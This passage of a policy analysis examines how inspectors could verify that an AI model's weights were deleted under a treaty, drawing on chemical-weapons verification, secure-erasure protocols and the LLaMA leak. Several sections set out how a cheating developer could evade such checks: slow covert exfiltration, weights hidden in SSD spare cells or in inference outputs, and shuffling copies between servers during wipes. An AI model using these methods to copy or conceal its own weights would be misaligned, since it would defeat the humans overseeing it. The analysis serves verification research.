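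In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used in making nerve agents to its declaration. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the additions to the Security Council in September, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. In July the Executive Council restored the voting and other rights that Syria had lost in 2021. In August inspectors checked the newly declared items against the amended declaration and verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, their first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

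Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) explains that the August figure covers only Category 3 weapons, which are unfilled. The operation therefore removed bombs that could have carried sarin but did not remove any sarin, and it left about 30 of the munitions reported in May for later. Inspectors cannot tell from an empty bomb whether the agent meant to fill it was ever made. The OPCW was already concerned about large undeclared quantities of agent before the discovery, and that concern remains unresolved.

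The search in Syria continues. In November 2026 the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, reported that her staff had identified more equipment that they believed had been used to make or deploy chemical weapons, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026). By then the Syrian government had handed over more than 100,000 documents. The OPCW (2026) had reported in March that inspectors were reassessing the whole programme and compiling a full inventory of its sites, munitions and equipment, instead of only correcting the old declaration.

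Syria's new leaders have good reason to expose what Assad hid, but they still cannot list all of it. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, bombing has damaged sites, and some of the approaches are mined. Inspectors can therefore be as uncertain under a cooperative successor as under a deceitful government, at least for some years.

### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW announced that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Both Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after exposure to the same agent.

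Britain attributes the attack to Russian operatives, and repeated this in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. The statement also cites the 2020 Novichok poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny as part of a pattern of Russian violations. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison in both cases, but the organisation did not name a culprit. Russia denies responsibility for either poisoning, and denies ever having had a programme called Novichok. This last denial is hard to believe, because Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, described it publicly in 1992 and Russian prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets.

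If Britain is right, Russia either kept some of the agent or made a little more later. The OPCW could have verified every tonne Russia declared and still missed it, because the attackers needed only a small bottle. Inspectors can find a hidden depot by its guards and traffic, but an amount that fits in a coat pocket needs neither. In this respect, a Novichok is the chemical weapon most like a model file on a portable drive, although using the file doesn't deplete it.

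### Challenge inspections

Under the Convention, any party with such a suspicion may ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope, but only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours.

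The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at the airport or border crossing. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108 hours. Meanwhile, it must record vehicles leaving the site, and inspectors can check those vehicles for weapons. Under managed access, the state may cover equipment, shut down computers and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random, but it must make a reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means.

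With the minimum notice, up to five days can pass before inspectors first see inside the site. A state would struggle to empty a bunker of shells in that time without anyone noticing the trucks, and residues would remain. But a developer could send a model elsewhere within hours, even over a slow connection, and then erase the original. Inspectors would therefore need to freeze an AI site's network connections before giving notice of a challenge inspection, a step the chemical rules never needed to include.

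No party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. A government that asks for one must reveal at least some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The accuser may also face a request in return. Governments have preferred quieter methods. For example, after Salisbury, Britain invited OPCW experts to take their own samples in England rather than demand access to a site in Russia.

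The Convention does not allow the OPCW's staff to start an investigation on their own initiative, as Arias reminded the Executive Council in 2025. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would grant a strong right on paper, but its use would depend entirely on one government's willingness to accuse another.

### What brought the omissions to light

| Omission | First declaration | Disclosure | What led to it |
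|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's biological weapons programme | 1991 | 1995 | Import records, then a defector and the documents that followed |
| Iraq's production of VX in quantity | 1991 | 1995 | Inspectors' questions about precursors, then the same defection |
| Libya's filled mustard shells | 2004 | 2011 | A new government |
| Syria's undeclared bombs and production facility | 2013 | 2026 | A new government, documents, interviews and searches |

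Chemical residues were good evidence that a declaration was wrong. Soil at al-Sayed contradicted Syria's declaration while Assad was still in power and his officials were still issuing denials. But inspectors can seldom work out the original quantity of a chemical from a trace, as the VX dump in Iraq showed, and they cannot use a trace to find material that has been moved.

Inspectors learned quantities from production and purchase records, which were most useful when someone outside the suspect's control had kept them. UNSCOM used the Soviet list of missiles to account for nearly all of them. Iraq's air force record made the account of its chemical weapons less certain, because nobody could check the record against another source.

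Insiders gave inspectors names, places and motives. Inspectors learned more in the few weeks after Kamel's defection than from years of questioning, mainly because the defection frightened Iraq into releasing documents. But inspectors could not treat his testimony as proof, and they gave too little weight to the part that turned out to matter most.

Inspectors got the fullest access after a change of government, in Libya and again in Syria. No verification system can plan for such a change, and in both countries it came through war. In Iraq it came through an invasion that Iraq's opponents had justified partly by gaps in its account of its weapons.

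The table includes only omissions that were discovered, so nobody can use it to estimate how often inspectors detect them. Inspectors verifying a model's deletion would have no residues to test and would have to rely on the other kinds of evidence: storage and network logs (preferably held by a cloud provider rather than the developer), records of who bought the drives, and engineers who know where the copies went and are willing to talk.

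## Erasure: proving that a machine no longer holds the weights

Inspectors with access to one of the developer's machines can test how much space it has left for a hidden copy of the model, instead of relying on its logs. In a proof of secure erasure, the machine fills its memory, including its drives, with data chosen by the inspectors, and then proves that the data are there. If the data take up all the space, the machine cannot also hold the model.

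### Why an operator's own report is not enough

Companies and governments routinely erase storage before they sell, reuse or scrap equipment. The main American reference is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, current edition September 2025). It defines sanitisation as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Like the Convention's phrase "essentially irreversible", this sets a practical standard.

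The guidelines recognise three levels of sanitisation. Clearing overwrites the data using the device's standard commands, which prevents recovery with ordinary software. Purging is meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory, and its methods include using special erase commands built into drives and erasing an encrypted drive's key. Destroying makes the device unusable.

For most techniques, the current edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* refers readers to other standards, mainly IEEE 2883 and National Security Agency specifications. It also discusses how to establish trust in a vendor's method of clearing or purging. Users need some basis for that trust because a drive's erase command typically reports only success or failure.

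These rules are for an owner who wants the data gone and fears that a stranger will recover it from a discarded drive. In a deletion treaty, the owner is the party under suspicion. In their July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard assumed that an organisation can identify where its information is, and warned that one that can't would probably lose control of some of it. The draft included a sample certificate for recording the erasure. A developer that had kept the model could fill in the same certificate as an honest one, and a rival government could not tell the two apart. Iraq's account of the weapons it destroyed in 1991 had the same weakness.

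### Filling the memory with the verifier's data

Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the first software-based proof of secure erasure in 2010. They had in mind small embedded devices, such as sensors, that might be infected with malware. An infected device may falsely report that it has deleted the malware, so their protocol tests its memory instead:

1. The verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold.
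2. The device stores the data, overwriting what was there.
3. The device computes a short digest of all the data, using the last bits it received as a key.
4. The verifier computes the same digest from its own copy and compares the two.

Random data cannot be compressed, so a device with 100 kilobytes of memory needs all of it to store 100 kilobytes of random data. The device also cannot process the data as they arrive and then discard them, because it receives the key last. In practice, a small part of the memory must hold the program that carries out these steps.

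A drawback of the protocol is that the verifier has to send as much data as the device can hold. The protocol's security also rests on an informal argument, as Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) note in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. A dishonest device could also forward the data to another computer, which would compute the digest for it. The verifier therefore has to isolate the device, for example by jamming its radio or putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks signals.

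Later protocols replace the single digest with many small challenges, in which the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen memory locations. A developer that withholds a fraction *f* of the memory passes *r* challenges with a probability of about (1 − *f*)^*r*. If it hides the one-terabyte model on a server with 15 terabytes of drives, its chance of escaping detection after about 100 challenges is roughly 1 in 1,000. Detecting a one-gigabyte fragment with the same confidence takes about 104,000 challenges, or under two minutes at a millisecond each.

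### Generating the fill from a seed

Sending all the fill data to AI hardware is slow. In *Memory Wipes*, which describes experiments that the engineering company Amodo Design carried out in 2026, samdorey estimates that a rack of AI servers would need about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send over a 400-gigabit link.

The verifier can instead send a short random seed from which the machine generates the fill. But a cheating machine could then store only the seed, keep the model in the rest of its memory, and calculate each answer when asked, so the protocol has to make that calculation too slow for this to work.

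Stefan Dziembowski, Tomasz Kazana and Daniel Wichs published a way of doing this in 2011, using a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to their starting point. Each node has a label, a short block of data that the machine calculates with a hash function. In the version that Amodo used, the label of node *n* is:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

Here *H* is the hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the node's parents (the nodes whose arrows lead into it), and ‖ joins items end to end. A node without parents has the label H(n). The machine can calculate any other node's label only once it has the labels of all that node's parents.

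The pattern of arrows determines how hard it is to cheat. In a simple chain, where each node has one parent, a cheating machine could keep only every tenth label and rebuild any other with at most nine hashes. It would free 90 per cent of its memory and still answer almost instantly.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, designed a graph that prevents a machine from storing only some of the required labels and quickly recalculating the rest. Suppose the machine should store 1,000 labels but keeps only 900. Whichever labels it keeps, at least 100 of the required ones will each lie at the end of a long chain of missing labels, which the machine must recalculate in order. γ (gamma) is the minimum number of hashes needed to rebuild such a label. The honest machine also calculates many intermediate labels, but it can overwrite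 these as it goes, so it needs very little extra working space.

The verifier then times the challenges. A machine that has stored the right label only has to look it up, which takes about 100 nanoseconds in working memory. A machine that has discarded it must perform at least γ hashes. If *q* is the number of hashes that a cheat can perform before the deadline, the protocol is secure when:

q < γ

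Amodo measured 40.9 million hashes a second on a server processor and assumed a deadline of one millisecond, so *q* was 40,900. The graph's design requires γ to be a power of two, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536. Rebuilding a missing label would therefore take at least 1.6 milliseconds, so the answer would miss the deadline.

The margin is small, because a developer that could hash more than 1.6 times as fast as Amodo's processor would meet the deadline. The verifier must therefore base *q* on the fastest hardware the developer might have. Raising γ to 131,072 would double the margin and increase the computation needed to fill the memory by only about an eighth.

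### Help from outside the machine

Bursuc and colleagues also dealt with the problem of isolation. They assume that the dishonest machine has a distant accomplice with unlimited memory and computing power. The accomplice sees all the messages and can choose what the machine stores before each challenge, but it is too far away to receive a challenge and return an answer before the deadline. If *q* is less than γ, they prove that the chance of cheating successfully is limited to:

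P(pass) ≤ (M′/m)^r + 2^(−w₀)

In this formula, *m* is the number of labels the machine should hold, *M′* is roughly the number that would fit in the space the cheat uses for its answers, and *r* is the number of challenges. The last term is negligible for labels of ordinary length. By this formula, if a device has 100 kilobytes of memory, 112 challenges are enough to keep the chance that malware of 6 kilobytes or more survives undetected to 1 in 1,000.

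This result assumes that the cheat computes only hashes that belong to the graph and never guesses. Bursuc and colleagues prove a weaker limit for cheats that may do anything, and the gap between the two limits grows with the size of the memory. For 15 terabytes of drives, 32-byte labels and a *q* of 40,900, the weaker limit does not rule out a cheat that frees up to about a fifth of the space, or around 3 terabytes, which is enough for three copies of the example model. No known attack exploits this gap, and Bursuc and colleagues leave closing it to future work.

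In a data centre, the accomplice could be the server in the next rack. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, estimates that a server can fetch data from another server's memory in one to two microseconds over a fast network. Amodo's deadline of one millisecond, at least 500 times as long, prevents a machine from recalculating labels but leaves it time to fetch them from another server.

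A shorter deadline might exclude neighbouring servers too, since a server reads its own memory in 0.2 microseconds or less. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration of a timing test over a network telling one server's memory from another's. For now, inspectors would have to physically disconnect each machine or wipe all connected machines at the same time. If they wiped two connected servers one after the other, the developer could move the model to the second while inspectors wiped the first, then move it back. Each move could take as little as 20 seconds.

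### Tests on microcontrollers and AI servers

Gil-Pons and colleagues were the first to test these protocols side by side on real devices. They ran seven of them on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, the small chips found in sensors and household gadgets. A laptop about a metre away acted as the verifier over Bluetooth. The table gives results for five protocols on the fastest chip, each with its quickest hash function. One of the five, by Nikolaos Karvelas and Aggelos Kiayias, dates from 2014.

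| Protocol | Source of the fill | Secure against distant help | Share of memory erased | Time for 8 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Verifier sends it | No | All | 23.2 seconds |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | Device generates it | No | All | 1.9 seconds |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Device generates it | No | 1/32 | 1.3 seconds |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Verifier sends it | Yes | 90 per cent | 29.7 seconds |
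| Bursuc and colleagues, graph | Device generates it | Yes | 90 per cent | 8.7 seconds |

The 90 per cent figures assume 71 challenges and allow a cheat a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. No protocol was best in every setting. On the two slower chips, which used a simpler Bluetooth module, Perito and Tsudik's protocol took under three seconds to erase 2 kilobytes, while the graph protocol took 13 seconds on one chip and 31 on the other. The experiment measured speed and memory use but took its security ratings from the earlier literature, so it does not show how the protocols would withstand a determined attack. It also erased only a fixed block of each chip's memory.

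Amodo worked with much larger memories, starting with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer with 2 gigabytes of working memory and an attached solid-state drive. Its engineers removed almost everything from the operating system, including the display drivers, and built the erasure program into the system's core. When they misjudged which memory the system still needed, the program or the whole computer crashed. A simple early version, which used only one processor thread, wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the working memory and all of the drive. It was slow, so the engineers then worked on making it faster.

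The company then moved to a server with NVIDIA's H200 chips, a later model than the H100. To fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) of memory, the machine had to store 4.4 billion labels. Using a single graph of that size would have meant computing 9.1 trillion labels, including intermediate ones, or about 2,084 for each one stored. At the measured rate, this would have taken 61 hours.

Amodo shortened this by dividing the memory into 2-mebibyte chunks, each with its own small graph of 65,536 stored labels. There are 66,560 chunks in 130 gibibytes. Smaller graphs need fewer intermediate labels for each stored one, and the processor can work on 32 chunks at once. The graphics chips fill their own memory using a different hash function, which makes it harder to cheat by using them to help the main processor.

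Scaling up from these tests, Amodo estimated that wiping the volatile memory of a GB200 compute tray, a newer NVIDIA server unit, would take about 43 minutes. Volatile memory loses its contents when the power is off. The company has not reported wiping an actual GB200 tray. It also assumed the one-millisecond deadline and has not yet published timings for the challenge phase.

Drives take far longer. Amodo tested a one-terabyte solid-state drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second. The drive held that speed for about the first 12 gibibytes, then slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second. Filling it took about 95 minutes, compared with four minutes at the advertised speed. At the measured rate, filling the 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might reduce this.

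These results correct Amodo's original analysis, which left out the requirement to store only labels that are hard to rebuild, so its wipe times were not for a secure protocol. The company found and published the mistake itself. In a treaty, both sides would want their own experts to check the code and the choice of γ before relying on a wipe, because a flawed protocol can run faster than a sound one and still report success.

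A day of downtime is a serious drawback for Amodo's intended use, which is to help verify that AI machines run only the work their owners have declared. That could mean wiping the same machines repeatedly. A day matters little for a treaty that orders one model deleted once, especially compared with the four years the main plant at Blue Grass took to destroy its munitions.

### Space that a wipe does not reach

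A machine needs some working software to carry out the wipe, and it cannot overwrite that software while using it. Amodo expects the unwiped memory to total less than one gibibyte per machine. That is about a thousandth of the size of the example model, so a single machine could not hide the whole file there. But a developer could split the model across about 930 machines with a full gibibyte each, or about 470 for the 4-bit version. The real number would be higher because the wiping software takes up part of the space. Large AI data centres have many more than 930 machines, so inspectors cannot treat a small remainder on each machine as harmless.

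Solid-state drives have more memory that a check can miss. They contain more flash memory than their stated capacity, because cells wear out and need replacing. The drive's controller decides which cells to use, and ordinary commands cannot reach the spare ones. A spare capacity of 7 per cent is common, which on 15 terabytes of drives comes to about 1 terabyte, the size of the example model. A developer that could rewrite the controller's software might keep the model in the spare cells and answer every challenge correctly from the rest. Cankaya lists this spare capacity among the open questions for memory wipes.

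Verifiers also need to know how much memory a machine has. A hidden drive, or one that reports less capacity than it has, would escape the test, so inspectors would have to open the machines and check the parts. Network switches contain memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

Bursuc and colleagues caution that a proof of secure erasure differs from a tool that protects data against advanced forensic recovery. The proof shows that the machine has stored the verifier's data, but it doesn't rule out faint physical traces of what was there before. On a modern drive, the spare cells are probably a greater risk than these traces, since they can hold an intact copy.

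### Shredding the drives before witnesses

Inspectors could avoid most of these problems by watching the developer destroy its drives. As at Blue Grass, they would record each item, in this case by serial number, and follow it from storage to destruction. They would also check the hash of the file on each drive, since a developer could otherwise hand over blank drives, much as a state might hand over rockets filled with water. Destroying a drive also destroys its spare cells, and inspectors would not need to estimate how fast the developer can calculate hashes.

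Physically destroying a drive must include destroying the memory chips inside it. These chips can be about the size of a fingernail, so a coarse shredder may leave some intact. Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, a commercial guide, reports that IEEE 2883 no longer accepts shredding as a method of destruction. Treaty drafters could specify melting or incineration instead.

Volatile memory normally loses its contents within minutes of losing power, so it does not need shredding. Inspectors could watch staff unplug the machines, remove any batteries and wait. The developer would lose its drives but keep its AI chips, which cost far more. Inspectors would still have to replace or examine the small permanent memory chips that hold each machine's start-up software.

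For a single, final deletion, destroying the drives and cutting the power is simpler than a proof of secure erasure and relies on fewer assumptions. A proof is more useful when the developer needs to keep its drives, or when inspectors want to repeat the check without replacing the hardware each time.

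## Absence: why erased machines do not show that every copy is gone

Suppose that inspectors have wiped or shredded every drive on the developer's list and found nothing wrong. They know that those machines no longer hold the model, but the treaty requires that no usable copy survive anywhere. The argument that erasure cannot establish this has four premises:

1. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a copy never shows up as something missing.
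2. A copy is small and leaves no physical residue.
3. One surviving copy preserves everything the model can do.
4. A developer that has hidden a copy will let inspectors erase its declared machines as readily as an honest developer would.

If all four premises hold, inspectors can erase every copy the developer has shown them and be no surer than before whether it has kept another. But each premise has exceptions, and for some models these are large enough to defeat the argument.

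### Copying leaves nothing missing

UNSCOM could account for Iraq's Scud missiles because the supplier knew how many it had delivered and each could be in only one place. Nobody outside the developer has a comparable total for copies of a model, so every declared copy could be matched to a deletion even if the developer had left one out. Examining the original would not reveal the missing copy, because copying a file does not change its contents. An operating system may record when someone last opened the file, but an administrator can change that record.

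Cryptographers have met the same problem with encrypted messages. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, imagine that Alice sends Bob an encrypted message and later wants proof that he has deleted it, before he can obtain the key. If she had sent him a locked safe, he could return it. With a digital message, proof is impossible "using classical information alone", because Bob could keep a copy that works as well as the original. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) adds that a deletion certificate for ordinary data can convince Alice only that Bob has deleted one copy.

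Quantum physics offers an exception, because quantum states cannot in general be copied. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, Alice encodes the message in particles that Bob can measure in two ways, and measuring a particle one way destroys what the other would have revealed. Some particles carry bits that Bob would need to decode the message and others carry check values, but Bob does not know which are which. To delete the message, he measures all the particles in the way that reveals the check values and sends Alice the results. If the check values match her records, he has almost certainly destroyed the bits he would need to decode the message. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026) extends the idea so that Alice needs only an ordinary computer, although the server storing her data must still be a quantum computer.

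This exception doesn't help with AI models. Alice's scheme works because Bob has never seen the message, but the developer itself produced the weights, as ordinary numbers on ordinary machines. Today's AI chips also need the weights in that form to run the model, so anyone who has run it could have kept an ordinary copy.

A more practical objection is that good records can supply the missing total. If inspectors log every transfer from the first checkpoint onwards, the number of copies made must equal the number deleted plus the number still held, which is a true material balance. But the log must cover every exit and begin before anyone could have made an unrecorded copy. A log that starts when the treaty takes effect cannot account for earlier years, and one kept by the developer is only another declaration. Some exits must also stay open, because a server has to send out data to answer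 users, and a cheat could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes checks that limit how much can leave this way, but *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) states that such checks cannot prevent it completely.

### A copy leaves little trace

Copying a model may well leave records, though nothing like the chemical traces in the soil at al-Sayed. Network equipment can count the data passing between machines, cloud providers charge customers for data sent out, and many data centres have cameras at the doors. If a terabyte had gone to an unfamiliar address one night, inspectors would have good reason to question the engineers on duty. Such records are probably the best evidence inspectors could hope for, and an impulsive cheat might leave plenty of them.

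A careful cheat would leave less evidence. Developers routinely move terabytes, for example when they load a model onto new servers, and an encrypted copy of the weights looks much like an encrypted backup of anything else. The cheat could also spread the copying over 30 days. The one-terabyte file would then need a connection of only 3.1 megabits a second, less than many high-definition video streams use, and the 4-bit version would need half that. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies how compression makes weights easier to steal and recommends strict upload limits as a defence, though these would have to be in force before the copying began.

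The file does not have to cross a network either. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases (Keating, 2026, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted by van der Weij). OpenAI had good reason to make that delivery conspicuous, but someone smuggling a model out would travel without guards and hide the drive, for example in a coat pocket.

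### The hardware that a hidden copy needs

A single hidden copy preserves the whole model, unlike a hidden artillery shell, which is only a small part of an arsenal. But a stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and that takes hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for monitoring computing power because hardware is physical and inspectors can count it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. If inspectors controlled enough of the world's AI chips, a hidden copy might be useless.

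The strength of this objection depends on how many chips a copy needs. For a model to answer quickly, all its weights must fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run it. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte file needs 1,000 ÷ 141 = 7.1 accelerators, or eight in practice, the usual number in a single server. The remaining memory holds temporary data, such as the text of the conversation in progress. The table repeats the calculation for other versions of the model.

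| Bits per parameter | File size | Accelerators needed | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 gigabytes | 15 | 115 gigabytes |
| 8 | 1,000 gigabytes | 8 | 128 gigabytes |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 4 | 64 gigabytes |
| 2 | 250 gigabytes | 2 | 32 gigabytes |

Compressing the 8-bit file to 4 or 2 bits therefore cuts the hardware needed to a half or a quarter, though quality usually drops much more at 2 bits.

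Eight accelerators are far harder to find than a site for training a new model. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalent chips on the seabed. It estimates that the site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and expects that satellites would be most likely to spot it while ships are laying cables and lowering equipment. At 150 megawatts, each chip and its share of the supporting equipment would draw 1.5 kilowatts, so a server with eight accelerators would draw 12 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles. An ordinary office could house it with some extra wiring and cooling.

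Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a covert site may be hard to detect. Tracking works well against large violations, but a small counting error can hide the loss of eight chips. If inspectors tracked a million accelerators, an error of 0.1 per cent could leave 1,000 missing, enough to run 125 copies of the example model. Eight H200s would also fall below the size at which the MIRI draft requires a declared facility.

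A patient cheat could run a hidden copy without AI chips. A large conventional server can hold a terabyte of weights in its working memory and read about 500 gigabytes of them a second. A one-terabyte model that used all its weights for every word would therefore produce about one word every two seconds. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each word and would run considerably faster. The cheat could also store the file until chips become cheaper or the inspectors leave.

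Still, hardware limits what a hidden copy can do. A government would need a large fleet of chips to serve millions of customers or run a huge number of automated workers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their study to this scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. They acknowledge that a leading model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. A treaty meant to prevent mass deployment could tolerate some doubt about whether a copy remains in an office. But a single server might be enough for a model that a small team could use to design a weapon or break into a power grid.

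### What a failed search is worth

A developer that has already moved a copy elsewhere loses nothing by letting inspectors erase its declared machines. It may even be eager to help, since a successful wipe is good publicity. Inspectors can use probability to measure how little they learn from this.

Let *h* be the probability, before any search, that a copy exists outside the declared machines. Let *d* be the probability that a search would find the copy if it exists. A search can come up empty because there is no copy, which has probability 1 − *h*, or because there is one and the inspectors missed it, which has probability *h*(1 − *d*). After a failed search, the probability that a hidden copy exists is the second figure divided by the sum of the two:

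P(copy | nothing found) = h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

Suppose inspectors think there is a one in five chance of a hidden copy, so *h* is 0.2. If a search has an even chance of finding the copy (*d* = 0.5) and finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.11. If the search has only a 5 per cent chance, the probability falls to 0.19. Wiping the declared machines cannot reveal a copy that is somewhere else, so *d* is zero and the probability stays at 0.2, however many times they are wiped.

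These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the table below. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real model.

| Chance that the search finds a copy (*d*) | Initial doubt of 0.02 | Initial doubt of 0.2 | Initial doubt of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (declared machines only) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.09 |

If a government initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a hidden copy exists, a search that finds nothing would reduce that to below 1 per cent only if the search had about a 96 per cent chance of finding such a copy. Governments that already trust each other can accept a much less thorough search, but they also have the least need of a treaty.

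A developer's cooperation is weak evidence that it has no hidden copy, because some cheats would panic, stall or refuse. The calculation so far ignores this. Suppose that every honest developer would allow the wipe but only 90 per cent of those with a hidden copy would. If the developer agrees, the probability of a hidden copy falls from 0.2 to about 0.18. A refusal would be much stronger evidence, because in this example only cheats refuse. Real companies, though, might have honest reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets.

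Wiping also has benefits that the formula leaves out. It removes the declared copies, which thieves could otherwise steal, and any extra copies hidden on the same machines. It also forces a cheat who wants to keep a copy to move it elsewhere beforehand. That may involve accomplices and leave transfer records, which other kinds of search could find.

Everything then depends on *d*, which inspectors could easily overestimate. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, discuss a similar problem in privacy law, where a company tests whether anyone can identify individuals from a trained model. A failed attempt may mean that the data are safe or that the test was too weak. They want testers to try each method on cases where the answer is known and to state the smallest leak it can detect. Treaty inspectors could similarly have a separate team hide dummy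 files, then record how many the searchers find. The searchers would probably find a larger share of these files than of real hidden copies, because a government hiding a real model would have more time and more to lose.

Baker and colleagues also note that a party that wants to avoid detection will choose the weakest part of the system. Inspectors should therefore use the value of *d* for the best hiding place they can think of, not the average. Baker and colleagues doubt that interviews and whistleblower programmes would reliably detect small deployments, because so few people need to know about such deployments. They are more hopeful that security features in chips, or devices that monitor traffic between chips, could show that a model had stayed contained.

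### Four models, from easiest to hardest

The argument is weakest against a model that has never left one building. Suppose a developer trained it there, never offered it to the public, and let inspectors monitor the exits from the first checkpoint onward. The transfer records then provide a real balance, and a search of the building and its records has a good chance of exposing a copy. With an initial doubt of 0.02 and a *d* of 0.9, a search that finds nothing leaves a 0.002 probability, or 1 in 500, that a copy remains. Many governments might accept that. But the claim that the model never left the building is also a claim that something did not happen. If inspectors arrive after training has finished, they have only the developer's records and staff to support it, and an engineer may have taken a checkpoint home months earlier.

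Deletion is much harder to verify when a company serves a model from many data centres. Each site adds administrators, backups and network connections, and some sites may belong to other companies or to governments. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network. International inspectors would have needed access to a computer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory to verify that this copy had been deleted. Scher and Thiergart describe monitoring every running copy of a deployed model as difficult, and their most promising suggestion is to prevent the weights from leaving a data centre.

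Even a small risk at each site soon adds up. If each of *n* sites has an independent probability *p* of having lost a copy, the probability that at least one has done so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each site has a 1 per cent risk of keeping a stray copy, the probability that at least one copy survives is 18 per cent across 20 sites and 39 per cent across 50. These figures are illustrative and assume that the risks are independent, whereas real sites share staff and software. But even an honest developer could have about a one in five chance of leaving a stray copy somewhere because it lost track.

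In 2023 Meta lost control of its LLaMA models within about a week of releasing them. From 24 February, the company offered them to researchers it approved case by case. The models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. In early March someone posted a download link on the web forum 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the link spread quickly and that several torrents soon offered the model. In a torrent, people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down.

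Meta responded with takedown requests. Vice reported that one user's copy on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had gone offline after Meta complained of copyright infringement. The removal did not affect copies on people's own computers. By 4 March one user had loaded the smallest model into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact*, and a single high-end gaming card of the time had 24. LLaMA is now obsolete, but its weights are as usable as they were in 2023. For a model like this, *h* is 1, and the formula gives 1 for every value of *d* below 1. Even after years of searching without finding a copy, inspectors should remain certain that copies exist.

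Publishing a model's weights puts copies beyond the owner's control, just as a leak does. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026 and claims that it outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can run such models on their own hardware, which makes it harder for anyone else to see how they use them. Brännvall and colleagues contrast shared weights, which the owner cannot withdraw, with an online service, which the provider can shut down. If a treaty ordered Moonshot to delete Kimi K3, the company could comply fully and strangers would still have the model. Removing it from the main download sites would slow down newcomers, but it would not affect anyone who already had the file. To keep such a model out of circulation, a treaty would have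 had to prevent its publication.

### Knowledge that survives destruction

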